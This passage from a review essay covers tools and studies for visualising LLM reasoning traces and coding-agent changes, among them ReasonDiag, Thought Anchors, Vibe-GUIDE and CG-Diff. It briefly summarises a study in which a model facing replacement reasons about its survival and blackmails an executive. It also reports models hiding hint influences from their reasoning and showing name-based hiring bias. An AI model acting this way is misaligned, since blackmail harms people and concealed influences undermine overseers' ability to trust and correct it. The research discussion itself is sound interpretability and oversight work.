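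ReTrace doesn't check for errors or show which step depended on which. The researchers tried a node-link diagram but dropped it after four experts tested the prototypes. One expert liked the arrows, while the others preferred the blocks and the timeline. In dense traces, following crossing lines was no better than reading from left to right or top to bottom.

Even without arrows, the drawing's labels contain a model's interpretation. In one published example, DeepSeek-R1 works out that a girl needs another 5 dollars to buy a wallet, then recalculates and gets the same answer. Gemini labels the recalculation "Correction", a label meant for steps where the model fixed something. A reader who looked only at the labels might think DeepSeek-R1 had caught a mistake.

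In the user study, 18 people each read three traces, one as plain text, one as blocks and one as a timeline. Their summaries of the model's strategy scored a median of 1.5 out of 2 with either drawing and 1 with plain text, and they reported a lower workload with the blocks. With the drawings, they also estimated much more accurately how much of the trace was checking, but they could read that share directly off the drawings.

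The drawings didn't make people better at judging whether the model's answer was correct. Seventeen of the 18 were right with plain text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The questions were easy (one was the problem about selling 48 clips), so there was almost no room for improvement. Felder and colleagues also state that ReTrace doesn't show whether a trace matches the model's underlying computation. One participant credited the drawings with showing "the logic behind the steps" and how they connect, but ReTrace doesn't draw such connections.

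### ReasonDiag

Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, present ReasonDiag, which does draw dependencies. It processes a trace in four stages:

1. It treats each sentence as a step.
2. GPT-5 labels the step's role, such as planning or calculating, and decides whether it makes a claim that someone could check.
3. For each checkable step, GPT-5 reads the question and the trace so far, and lists the earlier steps that this one directly relies on. These become the links.
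4. A fact-checking program searches the web for evidence about the claim. Separately, GPT-5 translates the step and its premises into formulas, and Z3, a program that tests formulas by fixed rules, checks whether the step follows.

The tool flags a claim if the evidence conflicts or is missing, and it flags a step if it makes even a small unstated leap. The researchers made it this strict because they considered a missed error worse than a false alarm.

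One view places the steps along a horizontal line, with red arcs running from each suspected error to the later steps it affects. Another groups the steps into sections and links each step to its premises. Clicking a flagged step opens the evidence against it. One participant, a mathematics student, followed the red links back from the final answer of a 97-step trace to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it.

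To test the error detector, the researchers had people label 1,171 checkable sentences from 13 traces. On average, ReasonDiag found 80% of the wrong sentences in a trace, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. GPT-5 with a simple yes-or-no prompt found fewer of the wrong sentences (66%), but more of the sentences it flagged were actually wrong (43%).

When ReasonDiag flags a step, it also follows the links and marks later steps that depend on it, which accounted for 44% of its false alarms. In one trace, it flagged the true statement that any sum of consecutive integers is the difference of two triangular numbers (numbers such as 1 + 2 + 3 = 6). For example, 4 + 5 + 6 = 15, which is 21 − 6. The fact-checker took a related claim from the web as a refutation, and this mistake led to a run of 18 flagged steps.

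Chen and colleagues argue that such runs take the reader little effort, because the reader can follow the links back to the step that started the run. This is reasonable if the links are correct, but their test scored only the flags.

The evidence from users is weaker than in the error-finding experiments described earlier. Sixteen people used ReasonDiag on two traces, then rated it on a scale of 1 to 7. The average ratings were 6.25 for locating wrong steps and 5.44 for showing how errors spread. The researchers conclude that ReasonDiag helps more than plain text alone, but they had no plain-text group and report ratings rather than how many errors people found. One participant complained that with many crossing lines, "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which". Felder's team abandoned its node-link diagram because of a similar problem.

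### Links that readers agree on

ReasonDiag's links are GPT-5's judgements about what the text says. A newer study, *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026), also uses a language model to choose the links. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, labels the type of dependency between each pair of steps and scores its strength from 0 to 10. These scores are also judgements about the text, not measurements.

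Careful readers can agree on these judgements, so they aren't arbitrary. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) had two people separately mark the links in each of 31 traces by hand. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.92 out of 1. All the annotators were co-authors of the study, so other readers might agree less.

Models marked the links less reliably. The best one tested, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.65 out of 1 against the hand-marked links, on a measure that counts both missed and wrong links. A link counted as correct only if its type was also correct.

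Lee and colleagues then compared the links in the text with measurements of how much each step influenced later ones, and the two didn't match. They also found that reasoning models don't use most of their wrong steps to derive the final answer, so a red mark in the middle of a trace is weak evidence that the answer is wrong.

### Asking people which step mattered

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) directly tested whether readers can tell which steps influenced which. They had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solve school maths problems, and chose a target sentence from each trace. To find out which earlier sentences the target depended on, they deleted one, kept the others, and had the model write the target again.

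The model always chose its most likely next token, so only the deletion could change the result. A second model then rated how similar in meaning the old and new sentences were. The researchers counted clear differences as influence and clear matches as no influence, and left out the cases in between.

Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. For each question, they saw the trace up to the target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked, and had to choose the only one whose removal would change the target. As a hint, they also saw how the changed target began.

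Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. People with a background in science or technology did no better than others, and spending longer on a question didn't help. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time. On Qwen's traces the average score was 21%, below chance, which suggests that readers were drawn to the wrong steps.

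In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep and Charleston has four times as many. The target sentence multiplies 20 by 4. Most people chose the sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep, but the correct answer was "Seattle has 20 sheep." The trace repeats that Charleston has four times as many just before the target, which is presumably why deleting the first mention made no difference.

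In a stranger case, the model calculates that 16 glasses cost 64 dollars and then writes, "Wait, is that right?" This doubt depended on the first sentence in the trace, "Okay, let's see." Without that sentence, the model went on to state the total. Nobody drawing the argument would put an arrow from "Okay, let's see" to the doubt, and the most popular answer was the sentence that works out the discount.

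This is good evidence against treating a sensible-looking arrow as a record of what influenced the model. It is weaker evidence that people misunderstand the argument, because if a trace states a fact twice, deleting one copy may change nothing, even though the argument needs the fact.

The test can also count a change of method as influence. In one question, the target sentence finds a quarter of 16 by dividing it by 4. After the deletion, the model began to multiply 16 by 0.25 instead, which gives the same number. Because the model always chose the most likely next token, a tiny change in the token probabilities could have produced a completely different sentence.

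### Measuring influence with many reruns

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, reduce the last problem by running the model many times. To measure a sentence's influence, they generate 100 continuations that keep it and 100 that start just before it, so that the model writes a new sentence in its place. From the second set, they use only those where the new sentence has a different meaning, and they compare the final answers in the two sets.

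One of their problems is to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, which takes three digits, and each of the other four 6s takes four. The obvious answer, 5 × 4 = 20, counts four binary digits for every base-16 digit, including the first.

At first, the reasoning in the trace leads toward 20 as the answer. In sentence 13, the model starts to convert the number to decimal, and the share of continuations that reach 19 rises sharply. Sentence 13 matters because it starts this calculation, but it contains no part of the answer, and its importance doesn't show if the researchers stop the model there and demand an answer. In general, sentences that make a plan or reconsider an earlier step influenced the final answer more than calculations did.

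The same method can measure an arrow between two sentences:

influence = (chance of the later sentence if the earlier one stays) − (chance of the later sentence if something else replaces it)

In a problem about counting the 4s and 8s in a book's page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the chance of the later sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. But adding up the 4s reduced the chance that the model would go back and check the hundreds place by 0.22. This trace ended in a wrong answer, so a reviewer might well want to know what discouraged a check, but an ordinary drawing of reasoning has no arrow to show that one step made another less likely.

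The researchers also blocked the model's attention to a sentence, so that later sentences couldn't draw on it directly, and measured how the model's predictions changed. The two methods gave positively correlated results in 19 of 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together. Some difference is expected, since blocking attention measures direct effects and rerunning measures indirect ones as well, but it means that even measured arrows depend on the method used.

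Rerunning also takes a lot of computation. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so generating 100 continuations from each sentence would mean over 14,000 for an average trace. This is feasible for research but not for somebody waiting to review a pull request.

A model may also bring back an idea after researchers remove it, which makes the idea look unimportant. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept rerunning the model until the idea stayed out of the trace. They used a fictional scenario in which a model learns from company emails that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Some traces include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" and end with the model blackmailing him.

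Removing statements about self-preservation from the models' reasoning made almost no difference to whether they chose blackmail, while removing plans had a larger effect. An arrow from a self-preservation statement to the blackmail could therefore mislead readers, even though it would look convincing. Macar and colleagues caution that the result isn't definitive, because a model could be influenced by something it doesn't write down.

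### The trace, the computation and future behaviour

A drawing of reasoning may describe what the trace says, what produced the answer, or what the model will do next. The same arrow needs a different test in each case:

| What the drawing describes | What an arrow claims | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The written trace | The text uses one step to support another | Compare the drawing with the text |
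| The computation behind the answer | Changing the first step would change the second | Change the step and run the model again |
| Future behaviour | The agent will do the first thing, then the second | Record what the agent does |

A drawing can accurately predict what an agent does but give the wrong reasons for it. Suppose an agent's plan has an arrow from "get approval" to "send the money", and the agent always follows that order. The plan predicts the agent's actions well, even if the reasons written beside it had no influence on the agent.

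Some arrows are easier to check when the model is an agent, because its actions leave records. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a system that logs which command produced which result. When an agent fails a task, the system replaces one step, runs the later steps again and checks whether the agent now succeeds. The arrows to commands and results come from the log. But a fixed rule connects each reasoning step to the previous one and to any results it mentions, so those arrows are assumptions until a rerun tests them.

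### Diagrams made after the fact

When a user asks a model to diagram how it reached an earlier answer, the model reads the conversation so far and writes a new description of how someone could have reached that answer. It has no recording of its earlier computation.

A separate tool that draws the diagram may not have the full reasoning trace. Chen and colleagues checked what the major providers showed in March 2026 and found that OpenAI and Google gave users and developers only summaries of their models' reasoning. A tool that drew a diagram from such a summary would be selecting from text that had already left things out.

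*Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) varied whether the prompt showed the final answer, and found that models could also write seemingly coherent reasoning towards an answer they already had. They were poor at deducing the correct answer from a chain of reasoning alone. A tidy diagram that ends at the right answer is therefore weak evidence of how the model found it.

If a model draws the diagram before answering, the diagram is in its context when it writes the answer and can influence what it writes. A diagram drawn afterwards can't have influenced the answer, though it could still lead the user or the model to revise it.

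### When an influence is missing

An arrow can also be missing because the trace leaves out something that influenced the answer. Researchers often test for this by adding a misleading hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026), which covers 12 models, defines the faithfulness rate as the share of these influenced answers in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

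*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an open-weight reasoning model, meaning one that anyone can download. The results differed greatly between the reasoning trace and the visible answer:

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

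The trace left out the hint in about 12% of cases, and the visible answer left it out in 67%. A diagram based only on the visible answer would therefore usually miss the hint's influence, while one based on the trace could include it.

These figures don't show how often ordinary reasoning leaves something out, since the researchers planted the hints and counted only cases where the hint influenced the model's answer. The researchers also identified mentions by searching for keywords, so a trace could count as mentioning a hint even if nothing in it indicated that the hint affected the answer.

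*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes such omissions as a shortcut. In faithful reasoning, information passes from the prompt to the written reasoning and then to the answer. With a shortcut, the hint affects the answer directly but barely changes the written reasoning. A correct drawing would need an arrow straight from the hint to the answer, but a model that draws only what is in the written reasoning would leave it out.

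### Checking the argument anyway

A reasonable reply is that reviewers often don't need to know how the model reached its answer. People can check a mathematical proof without knowing how the mathematician thought of it. If the premises are true and every step follows, the conclusion is true, even if the author guessed the result before writing the proof.

This is a good defence of ReasonDiag. The mathematics student found an error in the subtraction, and it would have been an error whatever had caused the model to write it. Levy's results don't undermine this use, because a reader can check that 4 × 20 is 80 without knowing which sentence led the model to multiply.

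The reply works less well when the answer is a judgement instead of a deduction. Macar and colleagues studied this with 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint made a wrong answer more likely. For each question, they took reasoning that had ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They gave the model the question without the hint, along with the first few sentences of that reasoning, and let it finish. They then repeated this with more and more of the sentences.

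As researchers transferred more of the reasoning, the model chose the hinted answer more often. The increase was usually gradual, so there was no single false step to find. With a hint, the model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often, a sign that it was less likely to reconsider. A drawing can't show the doubts the model would have raised without the hint.

The same researchers had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job. They changed only the name on the résumé, to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. The name affected which points the model raised, such as whether an earlier job was too senior. Between Black female and White male names, differences in these points accounted for about 78% of the name's effect on the decision, averaged across eight prompts.

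A diagram of one hiring decision might link several true facts about the candidate to a sensible conclusion, and a reviewer could check every arrow without finding a fault. The bias is in which facts the diagram includes, and models' explanations almost never mention that a name influenced the decision. To find the bias, the reviewer would have to run the same résumé many times under different names and compare the decisions.

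## A live graph of the project beside the coding agent

In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) tried showing a graph of a whole software project beside a coding agent. The graph stays on screen while the agent works, and it updates when the agent changes the code. Most of the drawings discussed so far show a single change, plan or line of reasoning, and are not updated after the model makes them.

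The name refers to "vibe coding", a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025. He meant telling a model what he wanted and accepting every change without reading the diffs. Willison (2025), in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, defines it as building software with a language model without reviewing the code. He thinks this is fine for low-stakes projects, but objects to calling all programming with AI "vibe coding".

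People who code with an agent can end up with a program they don't understand. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their files, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent met more of the requirements in their first versions but scored much lower on questions about their own code, even though they could review each edit as a diff.

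### What the graph contains

Vibe-GUIDE's screen has a list of files, a chat panel and the graph. Each node is a "module", a part of the project defined by what it does rather than by which folder holds its code. It appears as a card with a plain-language name, a short description and a colour for its role. Opening a module shows its features. The arrows between modules have labels such as "drives" or "feeds into", and clicking an arrow shows a sentence on how that connection works in the code.

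The researchers illustrate the tool with a fictional developer, Ana, who takes over an expense tracker with a bug that treats two payments of the same amount on the same day as one. Ana asks about this in the search box, and the tool highlights a module called "Duplication & Transfer Detection" and numbers a three-step path through the graph. She opens the module, reads why the payments merge, and describes the desired fix there instead of in the chat.

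She can also ask the agent for suggestions about a module or add a module by hand. Focus Mode draws a more detailed graph around the modules relevant to her latest request, and she can keep any of the smaller modules in the main graph.

A module blinks when the agent reads or edits one of its files. Modules the agent changed stay highlighted until Ana's next request, and a separate list shows which modules and arrows the agent added, modified or removed.

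### What the model writes

Claude Sonnet 4.6 generates nearly everything in the graph. It receives the project's files with a fixed prompt and produces the modules, features, arrows and explanations, along with a list of the files and functions that belong to each module. An ordinary program computes only the layout. After an edit, the model receives the new code, the previous graph and an instruction to leave unaffected modules as they were.

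The agent's file operations are recorded, so a blinking module means that the agent did read or edit a file. But which module blinks depends on the model's judgement about which files belong to each module. In the refund task, the edit to `login.py` might make a module called "Customer accounts" blink, which would be a useful warning. If the model had put `login.py` in the same module as refunds, the reviewer would see nothing unusual.

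The prompt sets a limit of eight modules to keep the graph readable. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that larger projects lose more detail, as they do in Bito's diagrams. They haven't measured how much the division into modules varies between runs, and they don't report checking the arrows against the code. The tool doesn't save the graph between sessions, so someone who reopens a project may find it divided into different modules.

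### The experiment

The researchers recruited 16 developers aged 20 to 30, with a median of 5.5 years of programming experience. All but one used AI coding tools several times a day. They randomly assigned eight to a Graph group and eight to a Chat-only group, which had the same application and agent without the graph. The comparison tests the graph and its features together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

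Everyone worked on a modified copy of Python-Markdown, a program that converts Markdown text into HTML. They did three tasks, each building on their own code from the one before. The first was to add numbered callout boxes, the second to turn them into panels whose numbering restarts at each heading, and the third to merge the panels with the table of contents. Each task came with a written brief, automatic tests and a 15-minute limit. Anyone who finished early spent the remaining time looking through the related code.

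Participants then took a nine-question test worth 23 points. The main score, worth 16 points, covered the features they had just built. Five points covered a feature they hadn't modified, and two covered the order in which parts of the program run.

An answer earned each point by including a particular idea, in any wording. Three runs of Claude Opus 5 scored the answers without being told which group they came from, and agreed on 354 of 368 decisions. A fourth run settled the rest. No person scored the answers independently, so the agreement shows that the model was consistent, but not that its scores were correct.

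These are the median results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Measure | Graph | Chat-only | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features they built (0 to 16) | 6.0 | 5.5 | +0.03 [−0.49, +0.53] |
| Feature they hadn't modified (0 to 5) | 2.5 | 0.5 | +0.39 [−0.23, +0.78] |
| Relations between parts (0 to 18) | 7.5 | 4.0 | +0.45 [−0.15, +0.81] |
| Exact code locations (0 to 5) | 0.5 | 2.0 | −0.45 [−0.80, +0.12] |
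| Minutes for task 1 | 10.1 | 9.5 | +0.14 [−0.44, +0.64] |
| Minutes for task 2 | 10.3 | 14.5 | −0.53 [−0.86, +0.13] |
| Minutes for task 3 | 9.6 | 11.9 | −0.50 [−0.83, +0.08] |
| Extra minutes on later tasks | 0.4 | 4.5 | −0.80 [−0.95, −0.37] |

Cliff's delta compares every person in one group with every person in the other:

delta = (pairs where the Graph participant is higher − pairs where the Chat-only participant is higher) ÷ all pairs

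It runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means that neither group tends to be higher. Two groups of eight make 64 pairs with one member from each group, so the +0.03 for the main score means that one group was higher in two more pairs than the other.

### Relations and locations

The groups' main scores were almost the same, but the confidence interval is wide enough to allow a large advantage for either group. Neither group understood its own features very well. Each earned 44 out of 128 points, or about a third.

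The groups earned those points in different ways. Of the test's 23 points, 18 were for understanding how parts of the program relate, and five were for knowing exactly where something is in the code. Suppose, as an invented example, that the question is why panel numbers restart after a heading. An answer would earn a relationship point for explaining that the panel feature relies on headings found by another part of the program, and a location point for naming the function that resets the count.

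On the features they had built, the Graph group earned 37 points for relations and 7 for locations, while the Chat-only group earned 27 and 17. Chou and colleagues think relations matter more, because a developer can search for a forgotten location but may have to read several files to work out how the parts fit together.

They label the relationship and location scores exploratory and say they examined the split because the total might hide a difference in what people understood. That was sensible, but they looked at many measures in a small sample, and some were likely to differ by chance. The gap of ten relationship points is only 1.25 per person. The intervals for both scores over the whole test also include zero.

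Participants could also keep looking at their interface during the test, though they couldn't send the agent new instructions. The Graph group could therefore read the labelled arrows while answering questions about how parts relate, much as ReTrace's users could read the amount of checking from its drawings. Balepur and colleagues, by contrast, hid the students' code except for the snippets in the questions. The Vibe-GUIDE scores measure what people could work out with the tool open. They are relevant to a reviewer who would have it open anyway, but they aren't evidence that participants had learned more about the project.

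The score for the feature that participants hadn't modified may be a better hint that the graph helps people find their way around the project. It was a secondary outcome rather than an exploratory one, and a graph of the whole project includes parts that nobody has asked the agent to change. However, the interval for this score also includes zero.

### Keeping pace as the tasks built up

The clearest difference was in pace, the only result in the table whose interval excludes zero. Every Chat-only participant took longer on the later tasks than on the first, by a median of 4.5 minutes, while the Graph group's times barely changed. This comparison excludes one Graph participant because of a recording problem.

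The researchers suggest that the graph helped people carry their understanding from one task to the next. The logs provide some support for this. Five of the eight Graph participants looked at the graph before giving their first instruction in at least one later task. One of them replayed the agent's earlier changes to a module, then started the next change from there.

But the researchers hadn't chosen this measure in advance, and they describe it as the clearest candidate for a follow-up study. The recorded times also depend only partly on the participant, because the clock ran until all the tests passed and so included the agent's working time. People in both groups said they had pasted the brief straight into the agent. If the agent's first attempt failed, the participant would lose several minutes however well they understood the project.

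Because each person continued with their own code, chance differences could also carry over between tasks. An awkward solution to the second task could make the third slower too, so the two later tasks are not fully independent evidence.

### The graph for looking, chat for asking

The Graph group mostly used the graph to look things up. Of 241 recorded actions on it, 205 were clicks on modules or clicks to open further detail. Participants made 47 requests to the agent, about two per task. They made 43 through the chat, and the four that started in the graph all came from one person. Another participant said that when a change affected several parts of the diagram, it wasn't clear which to start with, and pasting the whole task into the chat was easier.

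Participants also used the graph to follow what the agent was doing. Someone used the graph in 23 task sessions, and in 12 of those they first turned to it while the agent was working. One person felt most in control when the interface highlighted the part the agent was changing, but lost track when the agent worked for a long time without stopping. Another couldn't inspect the graph while it rearranged itself after a change.

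This is more live monitoring than developers usually describe. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at one large technology company, and found that they rarely watched an agent while it worked. The graph may make watching easier, or the participants in the experiment may have watched more because they had 15 minutes for each task and knew that researchers were recording their screens.

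Once the agent had finished, people often moved on quickly. The graph listed the affected modules after 19 requests, and participants opened or searched for one of them before their next request nine times. The other ten times, they may have learned enough from the highlighting, which they could see without clicking. At least seven of the 26 requests that changed files appear to have produced no list of affected modules, though gaps in two of the logs may explain some of these.

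Participants looked outside the graph for ways to check whether the code was right. One wanted to write tests that the agent couldn't see, another wanted diffs, and a third would have inspected the complicated parts before relying on the agent. These are mostly statements about what they wanted or would do, which are weaker evidence than the click counts. In the experiment, participants relied on the supplied tests for much of the checking. All eight Graph participants admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them.

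### A means of orientation

The pattern of use suggests that a graph suits orientation, which here means knowing which parts a project has, how they connect and where the agent is working. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed uses drawings similarly, asking the agent for a Mermaid diagram of the data flow in big pull requests to see whether the main components are there and connected correctly.

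The interviewers count this among the shortcuts developers use to avoid reading everything, along with treating passing tests as proof that the code is correct. A reviewer who sees the right module light up and all the tests pass may think there is nothing left to check, even though neither would reveal the threshold fault in the refund code.

Codemaps, a commercial tool described in Devin Docs, draws a map of part of a project on request, and clicking a node takes the user to the matching file and function. Links like these might help users find exact locations in the code, a task on which the Graph group did worse.

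Chou and colleagues also point out that their graph shows where a change happened but not why. The reason is often what a reviewer most needs. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), Storey distinguishes cognitive debt from "intent debt", a lack of records about what people meant to build. A live graph might reduce cognitive debt without reducing intent debt.

### No faults to catch

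*Vibe-GUIDE* suggests that a reviewer could use the graph to see where a change belongs before reading the diff, but it does not evaluate code review. *Rasoi* (2026) covers a tool for drawing structural changes.

None of the three tasks measured whether people could catch a harmful or unwanted change. The researchers planted no faults, and all 48 attempts passed their tests, so the test results didn't distinguish the groups. Code that passes its tests can still contain unwanted changes, but the researchers didn't count these or record who noticed them.

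This also makes the results on trust hard to interpret. The Graph group trusted the agent slightly less, with a median of 17 on a scale from 4 to 20, against 18 for the Chat-only group. They also rated their own performance worse, at 3.5 against 1.0 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 6 is failure. Perhaps the graph made them more aware of what they hadn't checked, which would be good for oversight. But using an unfamiliar tool could equally have made them less sure of themselves. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need cases where the agent was wrong.

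*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) shows how such a test could work. Its 35 participants each wrote one short program themselves and another with a chat model. The experimenter then planted four small errors in each program and asked participants to find them. They found 88.5% of the errors in the code they had written themselves, 80% in the code they had produced with the model, and 66.9% in a program they had never seen, which had five errors.

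The researchers also counted false alarms. Of the marks that participants made, 2.4% were wrong in their own code, 3.4% in the model's code, and 12.7% in the unfamiliar program. Researchers could run a similar experiment in which half of the participants have a live graph, and check whether that half finds more errors without raising more false alarms.

The experiment would need a different mix of errors, though. Oertel and colleagues changed small details, such as making a number off by one or reversing a condition, and a graph with eight modules would seldom show these. To test the graph fairly, the experimenter should also plant larger problems, such as an edit to a part of the program unrelated to the task.

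## Diffs compared with graphs of a change

A live graph like Vibe-GUIDE's covers a whole project, but someone approving a pull request mainly needs to understand one change. Reviewers usually still use a diff for this, so a drawing of the change has to offer something the diff doesn't.

An ordinary program makes a diff by comparing the old and new text of each file. The diff lists every changed line exactly and doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about what matters. A coding agent that misunderstands its own work may describe it wrongly in a summary or diagram, but the diff will still show the lines that changed.

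A diff shows all the text that changed, but it can leave out unchanged code that the change affects. Suppose an agent edits a function so that it returns a price in dollars instead of cents. The diff shows that edit, but not the functions elsewhere that call the edited function and still expect cents. A reviewer has to already know about those functions or search for them.

The other weakness of a diff is the order of its files. GitHub and Gerrit, another popular review tool, sort changed files alphabetically by path. In the refund example, the reviewer would therefore read `approval.py` first, then the unrelated login file and the mail code, and only then `refund.py`, which calls `approval.py`.

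### What alphabetical order does to reviewers

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether a file's position in the list affects what reviewers find. They first examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects and found that files nearer the top tended to get more comments. The pattern remained after they accounted for the number of changed lines, the number of commenters and whether the file contained tests.

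They then asked 106 people to review a change to five short files, without telling them that the first and last files each contained a planted defect. About half the participants saw the two defective files in one order, and the rest saw them in the reverse order. The researchers swapped the files by renaming them, so everyone saw an alphabetical list.

One defect was much like the refund threshold. Customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should have got a 10% discount, but the code checked for levels above 2, so customers at level 2 didn't get it. When the file containing this defect came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) found the defect, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when the file came last.

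The other defect was a missing `break`, the keyword that stops a program from continuing into the next case in a list. Without it, the code doubled the shipping cost for British customers. When its file came first, 52% of people found the defect, compared with 43% when it came last. The difference could easily be due to chance.

Fregnan and colleagues report the discount result as 64% lower odds of finding the defect. Odds are the number of people who found it divided by the number who didn't, so the chance of finding it fell by about two fifths, not 64%. The figure applies to only one of the two defects, though later work sometimes quotes it as a result about bugs in general.

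About three quarters of participants said that the position of each defect had no influence on whether they found it. But participants had the first file on their screens for 8.6 minutes on average, and the last for 6.1.

It is less clear how many faults reach real software for this reason. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, traced 756,814 changed files in 182 open-source projects. They assumed that reviewers had missed a bug in a file if the next pull request to change that file included a bug fix to it. By this measure, reviewers had missed a bug in 56.7% of the files in first position and 61.5% of those in thirtieth position.

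That is a very small effect over thirty positions, and some of it may reflect the size of the pull request rather than the file's position, since only large pull requests have a thirtieth file. The measure is also crude, because it relies on words such as "fix" and "error" in the descriptions of later changes. It counts more than half of all files as having a missed bug, so it probably includes a lot of ordinary maintenance.

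Changing the order of the files wouldn't remove the problem, since some file always comes last. But it could put related code together, so the reviewer wouldn't have to remember one file while reading three others. In an earlier survey by Rahman and colleagues, only 10% of 1,355 developers considered alphabetical order the best order for reviewing a pull request with several files. Two thirds asked for files grouped by their dependencies, or for an order they could change.

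### An earlier graph of changed classes

Drawing a change as a graph is one way to keep related code together. Fregnan, Fröhlich and colleagues (*Graph-based visualization of merge requests for code review*, 2023) built ReviewVis, a tool that does this for merge requests, GitLab's term for pull requests. The graph's nodes are the classes and methods in the change.

*Visual Integration of Static and Dynamic Software Analysis in Code Reviews* (Krause-Glau, Damerau and colleagues, 2024) describes a diagram that a program computes from the code. The program parses the old and new versions, compares their structure, and colours each node to show whether it is new, deleted or changed. The graph appears inside the GitLab page, and the reviewer can move between a node and the matching code.

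Nine professional developers tried ReviewVis at one company, 37 people answered a survey about it, and 31 answered a second survey on how well it helped them understand a change. They generally thought it helped them navigate. These are opinions, though, and the evaluation didn't count the defects people found with or without the tool.

The feedback also suggested that ReviewVis offered little help with small merge requests and needed improvement for large ones. This is a serious limit for reviewing agents' work. Reviewers can read a small change easily enough as a diff. They would most want a graph for a large change, but that graph is itself hard to read.

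Krause-Glau and colleagues draw changes as a city instead, with classes as buildings and packages of classes as districts. Their program also runs the software and uses pipes between buildings to show the calls that occur, so a new pipe can reveal a change in behaviour that a reader might not guess from the code. But someone has to set up the actions the software performs, and calls that those actions don't trigger won't appear. The researchers describe the work as in progress and don't report how well reviewers do with the program.

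### CG-Diff

Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova (2026), in *CG-Diff*, also start from a graph but avoid showing all of it at once. They use the call graph to decide the order in which a reviewer sees the changed code. Their tool, also called CG-Diff, works in four steps:

1. It finds the functions that the pull request changes, and links two of them if one calls the other.
2. It picks out the entry points, which are changed functions that no other changed function calls.
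3. It follows the calls from each entry point to the functions below it, then to the functions that those call, and so on. Each entry point and the functions below it form one group.
4. It lists the groups, with the largest changes first.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a pull request changes five functions in a program that imports data. The reviewer might see this outline:

```
import_orders
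    read_row
    check_date
import_customers
    check_date (repeated)
clear_cache
```

Both import functions call `check_date`, so it appears twice. No other changed function calls `clear_cache` or is called by it, so it gets its own group. Clicking a group opens the full code of its functions, one below another, even if they come from different files. Each call in the code links to the function it calls.

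The reviewer therefore still reads the changed lines, which is a big advantage over a diagram that replaces them. But the outline contains only changed functions, so, like a diff, it would omit the unchanged callers of the function that returns dollars instead of cents.

Code outside functions doesn't fit this method well. The tool puts a changed setting or import next to the function that uses it most, and shows files with no changed functions in an ordinary file list. The unrequested edit to `login.py` changed a setting but no functions, so a reviewer would presumably find it only in that list.

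To see how often the method could help, the researchers analysed 9,310 pull requests from 77 popular Python projects. One in five changed no Python functions. In the rest, a median of 30% of the changed functions were linked to another changed function. The researchers stress that more than half of the changed functions were linked in about 40% of these pull requests, but that is about a third of the full sample. For a typical pull request, most of the outline would be single, unlinked functions.

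When the links exist, they often cross files. One researcher read 15 well-connected pull requests and judged that a reviewer would need to read 110 of the called functions to understand the code that called them. Of these, 58 were in a different file from the caller, so a reviewer reading file by file would have to jump to the other file or remember the call until reaching it.

### Seven reviewers, two pull requests

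Three professional engineers and four academic researchers then tried CG-Diff. Each reviewed one pull request in GitHub's normal view and another in CG-Diff, with 25 minutes for each, while saying aloud what they were doing. The order of the tools and of the pull requests varied between participants. None of the seven had worked on either project before.

CG-Diff seems to have made the code easier to navigate. One participant used the outline as a "table of contents", and another used it to divide the work by database type. Participants using GitHub guessed where to start based on file and function names. Several searched by hand for calls to a function, and one spent a long time looking for a definition before giving up.

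The study offers little evidence on confidence and coverage. The researchers asked participants how confident they were that they had seen most of the changes, but don't report the answers separately for the two tools. One participant felt that CG-Diff was missing some changes, although she said this hadn't affected her understanding. The researchers attribute such impressions to code outside functions, which the tool includes but not always where people expect it.

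That feeling is a real drawback. A reviewer who scrolls to the bottom of a diff knows there is nothing more to see, even if they read the last part carelessly. Someone using a rearranged view needs another way to know when they have finished. CG-Diff lets people mark a function as read, and a count of the changed lines they haven't opened yet would be a simple addition.

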